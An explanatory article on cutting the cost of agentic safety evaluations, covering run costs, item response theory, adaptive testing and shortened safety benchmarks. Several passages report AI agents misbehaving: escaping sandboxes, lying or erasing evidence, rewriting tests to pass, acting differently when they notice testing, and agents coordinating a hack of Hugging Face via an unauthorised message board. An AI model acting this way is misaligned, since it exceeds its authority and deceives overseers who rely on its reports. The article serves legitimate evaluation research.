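# Making agentic safety evaluations cheap enough to run during pre-training and across many models

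## What agentic safety evaluations are and what they cost

An agentic safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something dangerous, or tends to, by having it work on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Model developers, government institutes and independent non-profits run these evaluations. They became necessary when language models began to do more than answer questions. A model that writes programs, runs them and acts on the results can break into a computer or damage one, and its answers to written questions are a poor guide to whether it will.

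Agentic safety evaluations are expensive, which limits how often anyone runs them. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to make them cheaper, so that developers could repeat them during training and outsiders could run them on more than a few new models.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to act, partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and anyone who has a checkpoint can test it.

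### One task, from the first step to the score

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items, which in an agentic benchmark are tasks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows one task closely. The model had to fix a real bug in an open-source library of Python tools, where a function returned a file path with backslashes instead of forward slashes.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to open files or run tests. This software is called a scaffold, and here it is a program named OpenHands. The scaffold sends the model a description of the fault and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to display a certain file. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for its next request. Each round of request and result is called a step.

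This run took 45 steps. By step 20 the agent (the model and its scaffold together) had written a short script that reproduced the fault. At step 23 it changed one line of the source code to normalise the slashes. It then tested for a while and stopped without editing the source again. One such attempt is called a trial, and the record of its every action and every response from the environment is called a trajectory. To score a trial of this kind, evaluators run the project's own tests on the altered code. The trial scores 1 if the tests that failed because of the fault now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Otherwise it scores 0.

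Those 45 steps produced one yes-or-no result. A multiple-choice question produces one with a single short reply, and this difference accounts for most of the cost problem. The gap is a little larger than the step count suggests, because the model usually rereads the whole conversation at each step, so the total input grows faster than the number of steps.

### Capability and propensity

The same setup can be used for a safety evaluation by changing the task or its environment. For example, the scaffold can give the model access to a simulated company network and tell it to read a protected file on one of the servers. Success shows a dangerous capability, in this case hacking. Evaluators can also give the model the slash bug again, but in an environment where the quickest way to pass the tests is to rewrite them, or where a stray password opens a machine unrelated to the job. This evaluation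 measures propensity, which is whether the model cheats when it is clearly able to.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) treats capability and "Would AI agents attempt harmful actions?" as separate questions. To judge harmful actions, it rates incidents on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it). Deceptiveness is what the agent did to avoid notice, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. A pass or fail result at the end of the trial doesn't show either, so someone has to read the trajectory or pay for a model to read it.

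Developers also respond to the results differently, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. When a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, they may make it refuse certain requests from the general public. When it lies or does things outside its assignment, they may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

Capability tests are more reliable than propensity tests, but a failure is informative only if the model had what it needed to succeed. Giving the model the necessary tools, prompting and token budget is called elicitation. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model may read and write in one trial. Serious attempts at long tasks can use tens of millions of tokens. Propensity is harder to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring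 whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught the models to do well on the benchmarks for it. Evaluators who spoke to NPR also worry that models notice when they are being tested and behave accordingly. A cheaper propensity test doesn't solve these problems, because at best it gives the same answer as the expensive one.

### The bill as a product

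A rough formula covers the cost of any programme of agentic testing:

cost = models × checkpoints × tasks × trials per task × tokens per trial × price per token

The formula uses averages because a strong model may use ten times as many tokens as a weak one, at a different price per token. It leaves out the cost of the machines that run the tasks and of the people who build the tests and read the trajectories. It is still the right way to think about savings, because savings on different factors multiply. Halving both the number of tasks and the number of trials per task cuts the bill to a quarter, but the errors from the two cuts also combine.

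Most attempts to make evaluations cheaper reduce the number of tasks or items. Fluid Benchmarking chooses questions to suit the checkpoint being tested, short forms of safety benchmarks keep only a fraction of the original items, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) removes tasks from agent benchmarks. Optstop reduces the trials per task by stopping once an estimate is precise enough. Shi and colleagues reduce the tokens per trial by stopping a trial when its outcome has become predictable, as it arguably had at step 23 above. ASAP is relevant to testing checkpoints because it concerns agent tasks for base models, which have had no post-training and are hard to test on such tasks.

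Two further lines of work show the limits of cutting costs. The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied what evaluators miss when they use small token budgets, and research on rare harmful actions shows that evaluations need a minimum number of trials. The number of models and checkpoints to test depends largely on rules set by developers and regulators. None of this lowers the price per token, which depends on the model's seller, or on hardware costs if the developer runs the model itself.

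### What actual runs have cost

The best public cost figures come from ordinary coding, web and research tasks, not safety tests. Both use the same machinery, so the figures are a fair guide to the order of magnitude of what safety tests cost, but to little more.

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 trials cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 each. Their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per trial, which implies an average price of about $16 per million tokens across cheap and expensive models. Ndzomga points out that the leaderboard tried at most two scaffolds per benchmark and ran each combination of scaffold and model only once.

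Ndzomga also calculates that a newcomer would pay a median of roughly $800 in API fees (charges for using a model through a paid interface) to test one agent. The medians for the seven benchmarks in the cost table sum to $790, including $22 for a customer-service benchmark of 50 tasks and $276 for a web-browsing benchmark of 300 tasks. Costs vary far more between models than between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in open-source software, of which the leaderboard uses 50. A single task on it cost from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32.00 with Claude Opus 4.1 at a high reasoning setting, a factor of 400, and the median was $3.26. Testing an agent as expensive as the costliest run on each of the seven benchmarks would cost about $7,600.

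Those two models date from 2025. More recent prices come from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records what it costs to run current models through the OpenHands scaffold. Shi and colleagues retrieved these figures in June 2026, each for a single pass over a benchmark:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWT-bench (500 tasks) | Commit0 (54 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) |
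|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Claude 5" | $715 | $735 | $674 | $1,305 | $2,270 |
| GPT-5.5 | $760 | $460 | $300 | $122 | $1,453 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $935 | $810 | $64 | $297 | $641 |

All five together cost about $5,700 for the model listed only as "Claude 5", $3,100 for GPT-5.5 and $2,700 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model is consistently the cheapest. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most expensive of the three on SWE-bench Verified but costs less than a tenth as much as "Claude 5" on Commit0. Each model's prices are the same for every benchmark, so the ranking must change mainly because of how much the models read and write, which an evaluator can hardly know before the run. A development team also pays repeatedly because, as Shi and colleagues note, it tests again after each change to the prompt, the scaffold or the model, perhaps dozens of times in one cycle.

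Cheaper tokens have not yet made agentic evaluations cheap. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, observes that the cost per task has risen sharply, and attributes this to models completing longer tasks. It still considers models inexpensive compared with people, estimating that a frontier model costs about 3% as much as human work on tasks of the length it completes half the time. But finding a model's limits requires tasks near those limits, and these keep getting longer. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an extreme case in which METR gave six models the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, and allowed them to spend up to $10,000 on compute.

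Unlike a routine evaluation, which has its tasks and scoring ready beforehand, an incident investigation has to establish what happened, and it takes people's time as well as tokens. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a METR report reposted by beSpacific, describes how three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They were trying to understand how the company's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

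### Money and time

The time an evaluation takes and the money it costs can vary separately. Kapoor and Stroebl built software that runs trials in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which reduced evaluation time from weeks to hours. The token bill stays the same because the models read and write as much as before. Adding machines also can't shorten a single trial, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

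Some ways of saving money make an evaluation take longer. If the evaluator picks each new item based on earlier answers, or decides after every few trials whether to run more, the trials can't all start at once. This hardly matters to a developer who tests a checkpoint overnight, but it may matter to outside evaluators, who often have only a few days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its release. According to NPR, it received four and narrowed its assessment. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

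### Why test before training ends

The short notice is a reason to start testing earlier. If all the tests run in the last two weeks before launch, a bad result comes after the developer has paid for training and planned the release.

A better reason to test earlier is that developers can use a model internally, on their own systems, well before they release it, and a test at release comes too late to cover that period. Outside evaluators have mostly examined models just before deployment, but GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. Recent events give this argument some support. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing their RL training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

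These considerations support testing during post-training more clearly than during pre-training. A base model has had little practice at acting, which RL teaches later, and it normally has no access to tools or systems. The reason to test it is forecasting. If a dangerous skill grows steadily across checkpoints, the developer can anticipate it and prepare safeguards before post-training makes the skill usable. Experiments would have to show whether a cheap test of a base model gives that warning.

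Frequent testing quickly becomes expensive. *DISCO*, a paper on condensing question-and-answer benchmarks, recommends evaluating models as often as possible to catch drift, and gives the example of OLMo 2-32B, an open model with 753 public checkpoints. At $800 per evaluation, testing every checkpoint with one trial per task would cost about $600,000. With five trials per task, as in the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, it would cost about $3 million. Five trials is a reasonable number because scores from a single trial per task can be noisy. If every trial were a coin toss, a score from 50 tasks would have a standard error of about seven percentage points with one trial per task and about three with five.

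This sum is only an illustration. The $800 is a median of API fees for quite different models, and running a model like OLMo on its developer's own hardware would very likely cost less. The cost could also differ if an early checkpoint gave up at the first step or repeated the same actions until its budget ran out. A sensible developer would skip most of the 753 checkpoints, since neighbouring ones are much alike. Testing one in ten would cost about $60,000 at the same rate, but that still covers only one model and tests that do not concern safety.

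Testing many checkpoints multiplied evaluation costs even before agent benchmarks existed. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HELM, a large collection of question-and-answer tests from 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 per model in API fees, and roughly $100,000 in total for 30 models, including compute for the open models. Pythia, a family of 16 open models, has 154 checkpoints per model, or 2,464 in total. Researchers found that a small subset of the items in benchmarks like HELM was often enough, because there were thousands to choose from. Agent benchmarks often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so fewer can be dropped.

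### Recovering a score and recovering a ranking

A cheaper test replaces a full suite, which is the complete set of items and repetitions. The cheaper test's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the results the full suite would have given. Ndzomga distinguishes two ways of measuring fidelity.

The stricter aim is to recover the score. Let yᵢ be the full-suite score of model i, the average over all its tasks, let ŷᵢ be the score that the cheaper test predicts for it, and let ȳ be the mean of the full-suite scores. The usual measure is

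R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

It is 1 when every prediction is exact, 0 when the predictions are only as accurate as predicting the average score for every model, and negative when they are less accurate than that.

The more modest aim is to rank the models correctly. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), replaces each score with its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 when the orders agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Kendall's τ (tau) compares pairs of models instead and is easier to interpret. If there are no ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the chance that the cheaper test puts a random pair in the right order. For example, a τ of 0.80 means that the test orders 90% of pairs correctly.

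A short test can rank models perfectly and still predict their full scores badly. For example, if three checkpoints score 20%, 40% and 60% on a full suite and 50%, 60% and 70% on a short test of easier tasks, the order is the same, so ρ is 1, but the short scores predict the full scores with an R² of −0.75. Evaluators can often correct this by calibration. Here, doubling the short score and subtracting 80 gives the full score exactly, and Ndzomga fits a formula of this general kind to the results of earlier agents. But the formula holds only if the new model's short and full scores are related in the same way as those of the earlier models. A new scaffold can change that relationship, and so might a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training if all the earlier results came from finished models. The ranking is more robust, because any distortion that keeps higher scores higher leaves it unchanged.

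Ndzomga argues that most practical uses, such as choosing a model or scaffold or keeping a leaderboard, require only the ranking. Safety evaluations often need the score as well, because a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know whether a model has passed some level of dangerous capability. If that threshold were 50% on the full suite, the second checkpoint would appear to exceed it, scoring 60% on the uncorrected short test when its true score is 40%. The ranking of checkpoints within a single training run is even less informative, because later checkpoints are generally more capable, and a test could reach a high ρ by detecting little more than that trend.

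## Fluid Benchmarking: choosing questions to suit each checkpoint

A checkpoint from the start of pre-training does little better than guessing on most benchmarks, while one from the end may get most of an easy benchmark right. A fixed short test therefore wastes money on hard questions that the early checkpoint fails and easy questions that the late one passes. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that picks each checkpoint's questions based on its answers so far. They took the idea from computerised exams for people, which have worked this way for decades.

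The evidence for Fluid Benchmarking comes from real pre-training checkpoints, but only on capability benchmarks, where the models answered short questions without tools. None of the questions tested for a dangerous skill. The statistical methods are still worth learning because researchers have since applied them to safety benchmarks and to agents.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory (IRT) starts from a table of past results, with a row for each model and a column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the model answered the item correctly and 0 if it did not. IRT explains the table by giving each model an ability, θ (theta), and each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. In the two-parameter version that Hofmann and colleagues use, the probability of a correct answer is

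P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of passing. Above that point P rises towards 1, more steeply when a is larger. Strong models fail an item with low discrimination nearly as often as weak ones do, which often means the item is bad. Hofmann and colleagues found that many such items had wrong answer keys.

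Calibrating the items means finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the table of past results most probable. The evaluator then keeps the items' difficulties and discriminations fixed, and estimates only a new model's ability, θ, as the value that makes its answers most probable. Suppose every item has discrimination a = 1.5. If a checkpoint passes an item of difficulty 0 and fails one of difficulty 2, its estimated ability is 1, halfway between. If a stronger checkpoint passes an item of difficulty 2 and fails one of difficulty 4, its estimated ability is 3. Both checkpoints got 50% of their questions right, so a plain percentage would treat them as equal.

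To compare an ability of 1 with a safety threshold set as a percentage, the evaluator can compute P for every item in the full suite and take the average. This average is the score the model should get on the full suite, if the formula describes the model well.

### How much one answer reveals

Some answers narrow down a model's ability much more than others. The usual measure of this is the item's Fisher information:

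I = a²P(1 − P)

Information is the square of the slope of P divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. The slope, aP(1 − P), is how quickly the chance of passing changes with ability, and a steeper slope makes an answer more useful. The variance, P(1 − P), is how much the result varies by luck, and more variance makes an answer less useful. The ratio simplifies to the expression above and is greatest when P is 0.5, where it equals a²/4.

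If a checkpoint has an estimated ability of 0 and all items have a = 1.5, an item of difficulty 0 gives P = 0.5 and information of 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. An item of difficulty 2 gives P = 0.047 and information of about 0.10. The checkpoint will almost certainly fail the harder item, so a failure changes the ability estimate very little. An item of difficulty −2 is equally uninformative because the checkpoint will almost certainly pass it.

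Information adds up across items, provided that a model's answers are independent of each other once its ability is known. The standard error of the ability estimate is then about 1/√(total information). Ten items of difficulty 0 give a total of 5.6 and a standard error of about 0.42. Ten items of difficulty 2 give a standard error of about 0.99, and it would take some 55 of them to get down to 0.42. (Strictly, the formula gives a lower limit for unbiased estimates, which a test of only ten items may not reach.)

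### The adaptive loop

Adaptive testing uses this calculation to choose each question:

1. Start with an estimate of the checkpoint's ability. With no answers yet, this is the same for every checkpoint, so the first question is always the same.
2. Compute the information of every unused item at that estimate, and pick the item with the most.
3. Put the item to the checkpoint and mark the answer.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the answers so far.
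5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

If all items have the same discrimination, step 2 picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimated ability. Otherwise, it may pick a more discriminating item whose difficulty is slightly further away. For example, an item with a = 1.5 and a difficulty half a unit above the estimated ability has information of 0.49, compared with 0.25 for an item with a = 1 and a difficulty equal to the estimate.

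Step 4 needs a safeguard because, if a checkpoint has answered every question correctly so far, the ability that makes its answers most probable is infinite. Hofmann and colleagues therefore add a prior, an assumption about which abilities are likely, which has less influence as the checkpoint answers more questions.

The paper demonstrates the loop on OLMo1-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. The first few checkpoints got the opening question wrong and received easier ones, while later checkpoints got it right and received harder ones. The questions became steadily harder over the whole training run.

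Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping each test once the standard error fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took around 20 questions at the start of training and over 80 midway through. A fixed test of 50 questions would have been longer than necessary for the early checkpoints and too imprecise for some of the later ones.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

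Developers monitor a training run by comparing scores from one checkpoint to the next. If noise typically moves the score by two points, they can't distinguish a real two-point rise from noise until several more checkpoints confirm it. Noise matters less for a single test at release, where a two-point error seldom changes a decision.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured the noise by training a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They scored 21 checkpoints from each run on tinyBenchmarks, a set of 100-item versions of popular benchmarks. Other researchers had chosen the items with the help of IRT, and every checkpoint got the same ones.

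The short versions came fairly close to the average full score, especially with a statistical correction, but they were much noisier. On HellaSwag, which has 10,042 items, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 to 2.06 percentage points. It rose from 0.80 to 1.80 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 0.41 to 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correction slightly increased the noise on all three.

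The scores also tracked training less closely. Kendall's τ between the order of the checkpoints and their scores fell from 0.99 to 0.84 on HellaSwag and from 0.74 to 0.32 on GSM8K. By the conversion given earlier, the short GSM8K test orders a random pair of checkpoints correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 87% for the full test. Madaan and colleagues called this "the false promise of item response theory" and advised against using these subsets to compare models.

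Low noise isn't always a good sign, however. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) reports results for a 410-million-parameter model trained with eight seeds. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, was among the least noisy benchmarks, and HellaSwag was among the noisiest. One reason is that the variance of a pass-or-fail result peaks at a 50% success rate, while a model that guesses among four options is right about 25% of the time. Madaan and colleagues' models also scored near chance on MMLU, with about 26% at the end of training and a τ of just 0.09.

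Changing how answers are scored can also help, without any item selection. Normally the model picks the letter of an answer, a format that small models are slow to learn. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each answer, τ on MMLU rose from 0.09 to 0.95. Recording the probability the model gave to an answer, rather than just whether it was right, also helped on most benchmarks. These changes cost almost nothing, so they are probably worth trying on early checkpoints before anything more elaborate.

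*DISCO* keeps a fixed subset but chooses the items on which earlier models disagree most. One of its two measures of disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For each item, this is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the models' averaged prediction, minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The divergence is 1 bit if half the models are certain of answer A and half are certain of B. It is 0 if all of them are certain of A, or if all of them give every answer equal probability. The evaluator ranks the items by this number and keeps the top ones. Earlier methods first sorted the items into clusters, which requires more design choices.

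*DISCO* includes a proof that the item with the greatest divergence is the most informative single item for predicting a model's score. The proof assumes that the model is a random draw from the earlier models and that no two earlier models have the same score. A half-trained checkpoint may not resemble any of the earlier models. It could well fail most of the items that divide finished models, in which case the subset would be too hard for it. Because *DISCO* scores each item separately, it can also select two nearly identical questions.

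### Results on six training runs

Hofmann and colleagues tested 467 checkpoints from six open models. Four of the models have about 7 billion parameters (Amber, OLMo1, OLMo2 and Pythia-6.9B), and the other two are Pythia-2.8B and K2-65B. They took between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each model, spread evenly over its training. The six benchmarks were ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, WinoGrande (a test of commonsense reasoning) and TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods). They calibrated the items on 102 other base models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, leaving out relatives of the six.

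They used three measures of quality:

- Validity is whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that tests the same capability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. The measure is the distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.
- Variance is the sum of all the ups and downs of the training curve, divided by its net change. A curve that only rises scores about 1. A score of 20 means that the curve moved twenty times as far as it got.
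- Saturation is Spearman's ρ between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. It is close to 1 if the benchmark still registers progress at the end of training.

The table compares Fluid Benchmarking with two simpler methods. Both choose items at random, but one reports the percentage correct and the other estimates ability with IRT.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
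|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | Random, percentage | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random, IRT ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variance (lower is better) | Random, percentage | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random, IRT ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Saturation, ρ (higher is better) | Random, percentage | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
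| | Random, IRT ability | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Fluid Benchmarking with 10 questions has about the same variance as a test of 500 randomly chosen questions. Replacing the percentage score with an ability estimate accounts for most of the improvement in validity. Most of the reduction in noise comes from adapting the questions, and with 500 randomly chosen questions the ability estimate is slightly noisier than the percentage score.

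This largely answers Madaan and colleagues' concern about noise. They compared 100 chosen items with the full benchmark, so some of the extra noise came from asking fewer questions. Hofmann and colleagues compared equal numbers of items and still found tinyBenchmarks noisier than a random choice, with a variance of 30.5 against 19.8. Fluid Benchmarking had a variance of 6.1 with the same number of items. The extra noise therefore seems to come from giving every checkpoint the same items, not from IRT itself. On validity, Fluid Benchmarking had a negligible advantage over the best fixed subset, scoring 8.6 against 8.7 for metabench, which uses about 143 items per benchmark.

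Adaptive selection also avoids defective questions, because they tend to have low discrimination and so carry little information. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive sets. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training run, its estimated ability kept improving even though its percentage of correct answers on 500 random HellaSwag items showed no clear trend.

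The boldest claim is that 50 adaptive items are better than the full benchmark. The two differ little on validity (8.8 against 9.1) and saturation (0.86 against 0.85). The gap in variance is large (6.5 against 23.8), but the full benchmark's variance is also more than twice that of 500 random items, although asking more questions should reduce noise. This is probably because the measure divides by net change, so a model that ends up near where it started gets a very large value even if its fluctuations are small. The results by benchmark fit this explanation. With 100 items, adaptive selection cut the variance from 49.7 to 6.3 on MMLU, where models of this size can stay near chance for a long time, but only from 3.8 to 2.0 on HellaSwag. The improvement is consistent across all six benchmarks, but the averages probably exaggerate its size.

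Two of the three measures also reward curves that rise steadily, even though a model can get worse at something during training. Amber, for example, became less truthful during pre-training, as measured by TruthfulQA. But when Hofmann and colleagues calibrated all six benchmarks on a single scale of ability, Amber's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the calibration gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that follow the general trend. They went back to a separate scale for each benchmark, which all the results above use. This failed attempt is perhaps the paper's most useful finding for safety testing, because evaluators want to catch tendencies that worsen while general ability improves.

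### The cost of a calibrated bank

Fluid Benchmarking can evaluate a new checkpoint cheaply only because someone has already run many other models on every item. Those records are public and free for popular question benchmarks. For agentic tasks, unless existing leaderboards could supply the records, running 102 agents to calibrate a set of benchmarks would cost about $82,000, based on the median of about $800 per agent that Ndzomga calculated.

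The bank also goes out of date. Items that none of the earlier models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't separate two new models that are both better than the old ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular updates for this reason. When Madaan and colleagues set aside the 14 best of 70 models, they found that items that separated the weaker models well often failed to separate the best ones. A frontier developer, whose newest checkpoints may be more capable than any of the earlier models, would run into both problems.

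Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, predict a question's difficulty from its text, so a new question can be used without first running dozens of models on it. They call this amortised calibration, because the work of building the predictor is spread over all the questions it will ever rate. A language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its content, and a linear formula converts the embedding into a difficulty.

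They tested this on 183 models and 78,712 questions from 22 datasets, a few of which concern safety. They used a simpler IRT model in which all questions have the same discrimination. The predicted difficulties explained the models' answers about as well as difficulties measured in the usual way. Compared with random selection, adaptive testing cut the number of questions by about half on average and by up to 82%.

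These savings are somewhat uncertain because Truong and colleagues measured them, in an earlier version of the paper, on 200 simulated test takers. The simulated answers follow the IRT formula by construction, which real models follow less exactly. In a blog post, Truong and colleagues report that adaptive selection also did better than random selection on a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, but that check covered only one model and one dataset.

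The simulations show why a large bank matters. On one dataset, the adaptive test reached 95% reliability after 31 questions when it could choose from 5,236. With a much smaller bank, it did not reach that level within the same question limit because it soon ran out of questions of the right difficulty. Truong and colleagues therefore trained a language model to write new questions at a requested difficulty. For eight models not used in the calibration, ability estimates from generated and original questions correlated at 0.81. They still want human experts to review the questions for bias.

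Agentic benchmarks have so few tasks that the small-bank problem is severe. Amortised calibration may also work less well on them, because the difficulty of repairing a program depends at least as much on the program as on the description of the fault, and the task's text often contains only the description.

### Information per token

Counting items makes sense when they all cost about the same, but they often don't, even among plain questions. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) found that an average question about errors in data tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. They therefore divide each item's information by the average number of tokens that earlier models used on it, and pick the item with the highest ratio.

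Suppose the well-placed item from the worked example, with information of 0.56, takes 5,000 tokens, and the badly placed one, with information of 0.10, takes 500. The badly placed item then provides more information per thousand tokens, 0.20 compared with 0.11.

Krumdick and colleagues collected the answers of 65 finished models to 109,564 questions from 27 benchmarks. In each experiment they calibrated on 55 models and tested the other 10. They wanted to predict a model's scores on 112 sets of questions without asking it anything from those sets, which is harder than shortening one benchmark. They estimated several abilities for each model instead of one, and chose the questions that most reduced the uncertainty of the predictions. After 16 questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Reaching that accuracy took 141,000 tokens when they ignored token use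 in choosing questions and 22,000 when they took it into account, about 85% fewer. Picking the questions that used the fewest tokens worked much worse.

They also tried the easier task of shortening a single benchmark, using the same two-parameter model and selection rule as Fluid Benchmarking. The average error was 5.4 points after 16 items and 3.4 after 128, about the same as when they modelled several abilities. These figures are useful because Hofmann and colleagues did not report how closely their test recovers a full-suite score. An error of 3 to 5 points is acceptable for following a trend, but not for judging whether a model close to a safety threshold has crossed it.

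Taking token use into account also changes what the test measures. The selection moved towards short factual questions, including a group from MMLU that take about 120 tokens each, and away from intermediate algebra and a benchmark that combines reading with arithmetic. Krumdick and colleagues note that their pool consists mostly of short tasks, and that long ones, such as planning over many steps or using tools, may require abilities it doesn't cover. In a mixed pool, the rule would almost never select an agentic task. Kapoor and Stroebl's trials averaged about 115,000 tokens, so such a task would have to provide nearly a thousand times as much information as one of those MMLU questions to be chosen over it. An evaluator who cares about agentic skills would have to keep agentic tasks in a separate pool and apply the rule only within it.

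## Short tests for safety benchmarks

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Safety benchmarks could be harder to shorten, because most chat models already refuse most harmful requests, and an item that every model handles the same way can't help tell them apart. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried shortening safety benchmarks using what they believe is the largest set of answers so far, from 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total.

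The items are written prompts. Five of the eight benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB) consist of harmful requests, which a model generally passes by refusing. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, which a model passes by answering. The other two are Health-ORSC, which contains requests about health, and TruthfulQA. Each model answered each prompt once, in at most 1,024 tokens and without tools, and an automatic judge graded the answer. The researchers then fitted the two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark separately.

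### Few models and many items

Exams for people often have thousands of test-takers, but here the items far outnumbered the models, which made the estimates of discrimination unstable. Suppose the 50 weakest models all fail an item and all the stronger ones pass it. A steeper curve always fits that record better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit, whether the item is excellent or the clean split is luck.

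Short tests make this worse because selecting the items with the highest estimated discrimination favours those whose estimates are too high by chance. Information rises with the square of discrimination, so an item whose discrimination is estimated at three times its true value can look nine times as informative as it is.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore regularised the fit by adding a prior that makes extreme values unlikely. To check the effect, they split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items according to one half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. The prior raised the share that remained from 28% to 68% on AdvBench and from 38% to 76% on HarmBench. Even with the prior, about a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination was due to which models happened to take the test.

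Many evaluators will have fewer than 192 models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six popular benchmarks. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could estimate item properties inaccurately and rank models in the wrong order when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

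### Three abilities, and the trouble with one score

Each model now had eight estimated abilities, one per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations. They settled on three factors, which account for 77% of the variance between models:

- Refusal strictness is how readily a model refuses. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.
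- Truthfulness combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
- Contextual harm combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, whose abilities correlate at 0.58. It correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

The third factor has the weakest support. One factor explains 47% of the variance and two explain 69%, but the usual criteria disagree on whether to add a third, so the researchers claim only that there are at least two. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by string matching (searching for set phrases), so some of what they share may come from the scoring method and be unrelated to harm.

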